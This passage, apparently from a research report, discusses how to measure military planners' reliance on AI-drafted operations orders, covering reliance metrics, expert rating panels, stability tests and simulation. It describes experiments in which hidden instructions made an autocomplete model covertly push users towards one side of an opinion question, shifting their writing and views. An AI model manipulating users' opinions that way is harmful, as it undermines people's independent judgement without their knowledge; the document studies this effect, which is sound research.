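A further change to the experiment could separate the draft's effect on the plan from its effect on the wording. Half the officers get their draft as an editable document. The others get it as an image, so they have to retype anything they want to keep. Suppose text survival is 0.80 with the editable document and 0.45 with the image, and content influence is 0.40 with both. Much of the wording in the editable documents would then have survived only because it was easy to keep, while the choice of approach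 would not have depended on that ease. Some of the remaining 0.45 would be baseline similarity, because orders for the same mission share some wording even without a common draft.

Retyping is a better test than a rule requiring officers to change a certain share of the draft, because they could satisfy that rule with cosmetic changes. But retyping slows officers down and may make them think more about what they are copying. If influence fell to 0.10 when the draft was shown as an image, the researcher could not tell whether officers had followed the editable draft out of convenience or whether retyping had prompted them to reconsider.

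Showing that influence stayed the same would also take far more officers. With 20 in each of the four groups, an estimated change of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.40, so it would rule out very little. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.10 would take about 320 officers in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all. A military study would more likely have each officer plan several short missions, with a new random draft each time. That would produce more decisions per officer, but one officer's decisions are likely to resemble each other, so they would provide less information than the same number from different people.

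### Experiments with opposed models

Researchers have run large experiments of this kind with opinions instead of military plans. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others were split into two groups and used GPT-3, a 2020 model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

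A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it was bad. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the two groups' averages each differed from the unaided writers' by about 0.29, in opposite directions. The resulting gap of about 0.58 is this experiment's equivalent of content influence.

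Accepted text made up a fairly small part of the posts. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, mixed their own words with suggested ones in another 25%, and accepted 11.5% whole. One in four accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post.

Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. The model's effect was larger among those who took less than 160 seconds (0.38) than among those who took four to six minutes (0.20). They conclude that convenience added to the effect but does not explain all of it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because participants chose how long to spend, and the slower writers may have held firmer opinions from the start. Randomly assigning time limits, or making some people retype the suggestions,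 would have been a better test.

A survey after the writing task gives stronger evidence against a pure convenience explanation, because it offered participants no ready-made text to keep. Forty-five per cent of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Those who had used the critical model shifted the other way. Both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the opinions in the posts. The survey shift could be smaller because people wrote some things for convenience without adopting those views, but a single survey question is also a cruder measure than several sentences of writing.

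In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) re-examined records of 1,291 of these writing sessions to see how the influence had worked. They sorted the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics, such as mental health. A topic that appeared in the suggestions was more likely to appear in the finished post, even after they accounted for text that people had accepted directly. People therefore seem to have picked up subjects from the model and written about them in their own words, much like the officer who rewrote the northern plan.

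Part of that link may run the other way, because the model continued whatever the participant had just typed. Someone who began writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The analysis compared totals over whole sessions, which can't show whether the participant or the model raised a subject first. The difference between the groups with favourable and critical models does not have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to a model.

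The basic result holds for other topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants' writing and later survey answers both moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' report on the study when *Science Advances* published it in March 2026.

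These experiments may understate how much a full draft influences an officer. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites earlier work in which paragraph-long suggestions influenced people's opinions more than shorter ones did. A draft order is thousands of words long, and the officer receives it before writing anything.

Other features of the experiments probably made participants easier to influence than people in a headquarters would be. The researchers chose strongly one-sided models, and participants writing a post about social media had no commander to question them and nothing to lose by being wrong. A trained planner probably also has firmer views on how to attack a town than most people have on whether social media is good for society.

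Evidence from professionals at work is less direct. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, and were more than twice as likely to raise reproducibility. Differences between papers can't explain this, since both reviews concerned the same paper. But the reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. Only randomly assigning drafts could show that the model changed a reviewer's verdict.

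### Did the officer check the draft?

A content influence of 0.40 does not show whether any officer checked the draft. The eight officers in each group who followed their draft might have studied the map, tested the argument and found it convincing, or they might have signed without reading. Distinguishing between these requires evidence of how they worked.

Research on translation offers a useful way to organise that evidence. Hans Krings studied post-editing, the correction of machine translations, and in *Repairing Texts* (2001) divided the effort it takes into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the physical work of deleting, inserting and moving text. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find a problem and decide what to do about it.

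Text survival reflects only technical effort, and only part of it. Suppose an officer spends 40 minutes comparing the two approaches. She types 200 words of a southern plan, deletes them when she finds that the artillery would be out of range, and signs the northern draft unchanged. A colleague spends the same 40 minutes replacing 300 words with phrases he prefers and never thinks about the approach. Her text survival is 1.00 and his is lower, although he put much less thought into the plan.

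A keystroke log would record the southern plan that the first officer typed and deleted. Jakesch and colleagues logged what people typed, what the model suggested, which suggestions they accepted and how long they paused over them. A pause hints at cognitive effort but doesn't measure it, since an officer who stops typing may be thinking about the plan or answering the phone. Krings asked people to think aloud as they worked, which is more direct but may change how they work.

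The time a draft was open is better evidence that an officer did not check it than that she did. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word order takes 25 minutes to read. If she had it open for only 5 minutes, she could have read about 1,200 words at that speed, so she can't have checked it all closely. If it was open for an hour, she may have read every word, or she may have left it open while she was at a briefing.

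Records of which sources an officer opened have a similar weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy use of a model's output with little checking may be a sign of overreliance. But an experienced logistics officer may recognise a wrong fuel figure without opening a table, and consulting a paper map or asking a colleague across the room leaves no trace on the computer.

Asking officers whether the draft influenced them is unlikely to help. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only about a third of participants whose own view matched the model's, and about a fifth of those whose view did not, thought the model had inspired or changed their argument. More than half of those who disagreed with the model still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

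More specific questions work better. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written with an opinionated model. The interviewer replayed each person's session, stopped when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been planning to write at that point. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions, explaining that "they weren't wrong". Others also said they read each suggestion and kept it if they agreed with it. They felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later.

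An officer who reads a draft looking for mistakes applies much the same test. She may reject everything she disagrees with and still end up with a plan she would not have thought of. A researcher could replay her editing session and ask what she had intended before she reached the paragraph on the northern attack. Her answer would still depend on memory, but the replay would tie it to a particular moment.

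The researcher should also ask the officer about the plan itself, such as why the reserve is where it is, or what would make her switch to the south. If she can't answer, she probably did not settle those points herself. A good answer is less informative, because she may have learned the reasons from the draft. Bhat and colleagues found that after accepting text, people often adapted it to their own views and experiences, and an officer could do the same with a plan.

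Questions about the approach that the draft did not recommend are harder to answer from the draft alone. In the invented experiment, the researcher could ask all 40 officers for the main advantage of attacking from each side. If officers with the northern draft can explain the case for the south about as well as officers with the southern draft can, they probably considered both approaches, even if the draft determined their final choice. If most of them can explain only the approach their draft recommended, the draft probably also limited which plans they considered.

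## How can reliance be judged when no single plan is correct?

Content influence measures how much a draft changed officers' decisions, but not whether they were right to follow it. Appropriate reliance means following a draft where it is sound and departing from it where it is not. Researchers can score this precisely when they know the right answer to every question. No single plan for defending a river is correct, but researchers can still check parts of the plan and look for indirect evidence about the rest.

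### Scoring reliance against known answers

The analyst who sorted 20 photographed vehicles disagreed with the model on 10 of them and switched to its label on 6. Suppose the model was right on 6 of those 10 and she was right on the other 4. Four of her switches were to the correct label and two were to a wrong one.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios for such a session:

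relative AI reliance = (starts wrong, gets right advice, ends right) / (starts wrong, gets right advice)

relative self-reliance = (starts right, gets wrong advice, ends right) / (starts right, gets wrong advice)

The analyst scores 4/6, or 0.67, on relative AI reliance and 2/4, or 0.50, on relative self-reliance. Perfect reliance would give 1 on both. Someone who always followed the model would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1.

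Both ratios leave out the 10 vehicles on which she and the model agreed from the start, because her final label can't show whose judgement she used. Mistakes they both made at the start, such as labelling a truck as a tank, therefore don't lower either ratio.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance fell to 69%, but only the rise was statistically significant.

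People did not follow wrong advice in 72% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise it. But people followed right advice in only 30% of cases, about as often as they followed wrong advice (28%). They seem to have mostly kept their first answers, whatever the AI predicted. A high score on one ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the other.

A combined score can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

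### Separating how often from when

If a model is right 90% of the time on clear photographs, following it on one is sensible even when the model turns out to be wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore judge people by the expected results of their choices. They also distinguish following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases.

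Suppose five of the ten disputed vehicles were photographed by day and five at night. On disputed vehicles, the model is right 90% of the time by day and 30% at night. Every vehicle is either a tank or a truck, so the analyst is right about a disputed vehicle whenever the model is wrong.

| How the analyst decides | Expected right labels out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own label | 4.0 |
| Always follows the model | 6.0 |
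| Follows it by day and keeps her own label at night | 8.0 |
| Follows it on 6 vehicles, chosen as well as possible | 7.6 |
| Follows it on 4 vehicles by day and 2 at night, as she did | 6.4 |

Guo and colleagues call the share of disagreements in which she follows the model her reliance level. Here it is 0.6, the same as her switch fraction, and the best level would be 0.5. They divide her losses by the most she could gain from choosing case by case, which is 8.0 − 6.0, or 2 labels:

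reliance loss = (8.0 − 7.6) / 2 = 0.2

discrimination loss = (7.6 − 6.4) / 2 = 0.6

Following the model slightly too often did her little harm, but following it on the wrong vehicles did three times as much. She therefore needs to know that the model performs poorly at night, not just to trust it less.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants had followed the AI more often than was best, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. But most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

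Researchers could get some of what these measures need from work on an operations order. An officer can record a first judgement before opening the draft, and a researcher can restrict the comparison to two courses of action. But nobody can supply the right answer. Guo and colleagues use probabilities, but a researcher still needs many cases with known answers to estimate them. Their illustration of the method uses 4,000 decisions with known outcomes, whereas a brigade defends a particular river at most once, so researchers can't collect repeated cases of that decision.

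### Checking items against the higher order

Some items in a brigade's order do have right answers, because the division's order specifies them. These include unit names, the boundaries between brigades, the names and positions of phase lines, and the time by which the defence must be ready. Several of the errors that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk were in such items.

Suppose a draft contains 20 such items, 16 right and 4 wrong. One officer corrects one error but changes a right item to a wrong one. Another officer corrects two errors and changes nothing else.

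| | Corrects 1 error, spoils 1 right item | Corrects 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Draft items kept | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Errors corrected | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Right items kept | 15 of 16 (94%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Right items in the final order | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Both officers have a content survival of 0.90 for these items. But the officer who spoiled an item handed in an order with as many errors as the draft, while her colleague halved the number.

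These percentages resemble Schemmer and colleagues' ratios but don't require a first judgement. They are therefore easier to collect but harder to interpret, because keeping a right item doesn't show that the officer checked it. An uncorrected error is more informative because it shows that any checking the officer did failed to catch it.

With only four errors, 25% and 50% differ by one correction, so the example is far too small to rank the two officers. A researcher could plant more errors in exercise drafts, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for controlled studies. The planted errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, because an officer who spots a battalion from the wrong division might still miss a travel time that is half an hour too short. The exercise director must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that remain before troops act on the order.

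Weighting all errors equally can penalise a sensible officer. With ten minutes to check a draft, she might check the boundary and the start time and ignore the spelling of a road name. She may correct fewer errors than a colleague who started at the top of the page, but her corrections could be the ones that prevent two units from firing on each other. Guo and colleagues measure mistakes by their consequences for a similar reason. A military researcher could set a weight for each item in advance, with advice from officers who would have to carry out the order.

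The division's order can also be wrong or out of date. If the division has moved a boundary by radio, an officer who uses the new boundary instead of the one in the written order is right, and the researcher should update the answer key to match.

### Applying the Army's tests for a course of action

Army planners screen each candidate plan against five doctrinal tests before comparing it with the others. The tests apply to the plan, which the division's order does not prescribe.

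| Test | What a course of action must do | How one might fail at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance | It protects the brigade but leaves the enemy free to cross |
| Feasible | Fit the time, space and resources available | It needs the reserve at the western bridge in 20 minutes, but the drive takes 40 |
| Acceptable | Justify its cost and risk | It would stop the enemy but probably destroy two battalions |
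| Distinguishable | Differ substantially from the other candidates | It moves one company and is otherwise the same plan |
| Complete | Cover the main tasks, the support for them and the intended end state | It has no plan for moving fuel forward |

A researcher can measure reliance by giving officers a draft with three courses of action, one of which fails one of the tests. If most officers repair or reject the flawed course and keep the sound ones, they are relying on the draft appropriately, at least on this point. Donovan's recommendation at the Army War College, which ignored limits on resources, would have failed the feasibility test.

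Feasibility is the easiest test to score, because two people with the same map and planning tables should get about the same travel time. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on how much risk the commander will take, so researchers should ask the commander for that limit before the exercise instead of setting it themselves.

The test of whether plans are distinguishable can't be used when a staff develops only one, which is common. *What Is a Good Plan?* (Rasmussen, Sieck and Smart, 2009) cites research by Schmitt and Klein in which skilled Army and Marine Corps planning teams often built a single course of action and kept improving it, although doctrine called for several.

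The tests also set only a minimum standard. A plan that holds the bank at both bridges and one that keeps a strong reserve on the high ground may each pass all five. If a planner abandons her own idea for the draft's, the tests can't show whether hers was better. The Air Force trial that scored courses of action as viable and tactically valid has the same limit, since a viable plan may still be a poor choice.

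### Asking experts to rate the plans

Experienced officers can compare two workable plans. To keep their ratings fair, a researcher should hide who wrote each plan, whether the writer had a model's draft, and what that draft recommended. Every plan should also be in the same format and plain wording. Lajeunesse and his fellow captains warned in their Modern War Institute article that a model's output can be "grammatically polished, stylistically correct, and factually wrong", and a tired rater may reward the polish.

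Ratings can then show how officers respond to good and bad drafts. Suppose officers working without a draft produce plans that a panel rates 6 out of 10 on average. A second group receives a draft whose plan is rated 7, and their own plans average 7, so they gained the full point that the draft offered. A third group receives a draft whose plan is rated 4, and their plans average 5.5. They lost half a point, but adopting the draft's plan would have lost them two, so they resisted much of the bad draft.

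That calculation is useful only if raters agree on what a good plan is, and military planners may not. Rasmussen and colleagues interviewed 14 American and British planners, each with at least 18 years of military experience, and found that each national group thought the other's ideal plan was riskier than its own. The Americans wanted a plan to specify actions in detail so that units would stay synchronised, and believed that adding contingencies reduced risk. The British wanted a coherent plan that left room for decisions during the operation, and believed that making fewer assumptions reduced risk.

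One British planner described showing an American general a map with dots where troops should block the enemy's escape. The general thought two of the dots were too far apart and asked for proof, so the staff had to add exact grid references. The planner would have let the troops choose the best spot when they got there. Therefore, if an officer deleted grid references from a model's draft, an American rater might mark her down for removing necessary detail, while a British rater might give her credit for improving the plan.

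The researchers based their main comparison on only ten of the interviews, and nobody scored any plans, so the study provides no estimate of how closely two military raters would agree. Agreement between raters is low in civilian studies. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), experienced forecasters rated one another's written reasoning on a five-point scale, and the average correlation across 850 pairs of raters was 0.33. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI-written answers to management problems, and the average correlation between two experts was 0.16.

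Averaging over a panel helps. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters, a standard formula estimates how closely the average scores of two panels of *k* raters would agree:

panel reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If raters agree as much as the forecasters did, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.60 and a panel of eight has 0.80. If they agree only as much as the management experts did, the figures are 0.36 and 0.60. The results of a military study that relies on two or three retired colonels could therefore easily reflect the colonels' personal tastes rather than differences in quality. Larger panels don't remove a taste that all the raters share. Eight American officers might agree closely and still undervalue a plan in the British style.

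A language model could rate the plans more cheaply than experts could. In the management study, a model's ratings matched the experts' average better than the experts' ratings matched one another. But averaging ratings from 16 people removes much of the noise in each person's ratings, so this doesn't show that the model judged better than a panel would. A model that rates drafts from a similar model may also share that model's mistakes.

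### Testing whether the recommendation is stable

Another approach is to test the advice before asking whether officers should have followed it. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, ask a model to choose between two options, then ask again in four ways: they repeat the question unchanged, reword it or reorder the options, add details to the situation, and move to a broader or related situation.

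In the river example, a researcher might ask a model whether to hold the bank or keep a strong reserve. If its answer changes when she lists the reserve first, an officer has no good reason to defer to it. If the answer stays the same when she rewords the question but changes when she adds that vehicles can ford the river, it depends on a fact the officer should check. Vardi and Sedoc use the term "strong warrant" for a recommendation that stays the same under every change.

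A test of the method covered 100 choices across 22 topics. People tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven models. But agreement doesn't show that a recommendation is accurate, and a model with a fixed bias toward large reserves could recommend one every time without good reason. The method is therefore better at identifying advice that officers shouldn't defer to than at showing that they should follow the rest.

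### Judging the plan by what happens

A simulation or wargame can test two plans against the same enemy, but one battle with each plan is a poor guide to which is better. Suppose the reserve plan would stop the enemy in 60% of battles and the riverbank plan in 50%. After one battle with each, there is only a 30% chance that the reserve plan has succeeded and the riverbank plan has failed. There is a 20% chance of the reverse, and a 50% chance that both have succeeded or both have failed.

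A difference of that size would need nearly 400 battles for each plan to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. A computer simulation can run that many overnight, but a wargame with human players can't. The simulated battles all use the same assumptions, though, so if the simulation makes artillery too effective, the plan with more artillery will keep winning. Using a language model as the referee adds the risk that it will favour plans like those it writes.

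Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance on open-ended tasks by outcomes rather than outputs. They define appropriate reliance as relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome, and overreliance as relying on it and not achieving it. Underreliance means failing without the model when relying on it would have led to success.

This avoids the need for a correct plan, but it makes the label depend on luck. Suppose all the intelligence points to an attack in the east. A planner checks the draft, agrees with it and defends the eastern bridge, but the enemy attacks in the west. By this definition, she relied on the model too much. If the enemy had attacked in the east, a colleague who signed the same draft unread would, by the same definition, have relied on it appropriately.

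The definitions are also uneven. Evaluators must show that the model would have helped before they find underreliance, but they can find overreliance without showing that the planner would have succeeded without the model. Requiring them to show this too would be fairer, and it would take the same kind of comparison with unaided officers that measuring reliance already needs.

Ibrahim and colleagues note that the consequences of a plan may take days or weeks to appear. For many military plans, they never appear. An enemy may stay on its own side of a river because the defence looked strong, or because it never meant to cross. A brigade may also change its plan so much before the battle that the result no longer reflects the original order.

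Some earlier outcomes are easier to observe. A researcher could count the clarifying questions from the battalions, or ask their planners to explain their tasks in their own words. These measures show whether the order was clear, but a clear order can contain a bad plan. A stronger test would change the situation after the staff had finished, for instance by announcing that the western bridge had collapsed. Staffs with and without drafts would then revise their plans, and experts would rate the revisions. If staffs with drafts adapted more slowly or less well, they may have adopted a plan they did not fully understand. This is worth testing because people in the city council experiment who had a chatbot throughout remembered less of their source documents.

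### Matching the check to the content, and finding omissions

Researchers can check names, boundaries and deadlines against the division's order, and can check travel times and fuel by calculation under the feasibility test. For the choice between workable plans, a large panel of blind raters is the best of these options, and repeated simulation can help if they vary its assumptions. One score for the whole order would mix these kinds of evidence, even though an officer may be careful about boundaries and still accept the draft's scheme without much thought.

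Omissions shared by the draft and the final order, such as a missing route for evacuating casualties, are harder to score. A list taken from the division's order will include the tasks the division stated, but may not include those it only implied. The completeness test directs attention to missing parts, but a planner can satisfy it with a medical paragraph that omits the evacuation route. Raters with the same training as the officer may overlook the same omission, and a simulation that doesn't model moving casualties by road won't penalise the plan for it.

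To find such gaps, a researcher could ask several planners, before they see any draft, to list what a good order for the mission must cover. Suppose their list has 12 entries and the draft covers 9. If officers with the draft add an average of one of the three missing entries, while officers without it include two of them, the draft has probably led people to leave something out. If both groups include only one, the omission has made no measurable difference. The planners may also miss something themselves. If none of them thinks of refugees blocking the road to the western bridge, an order that leaves the refugees out can still get full marks.
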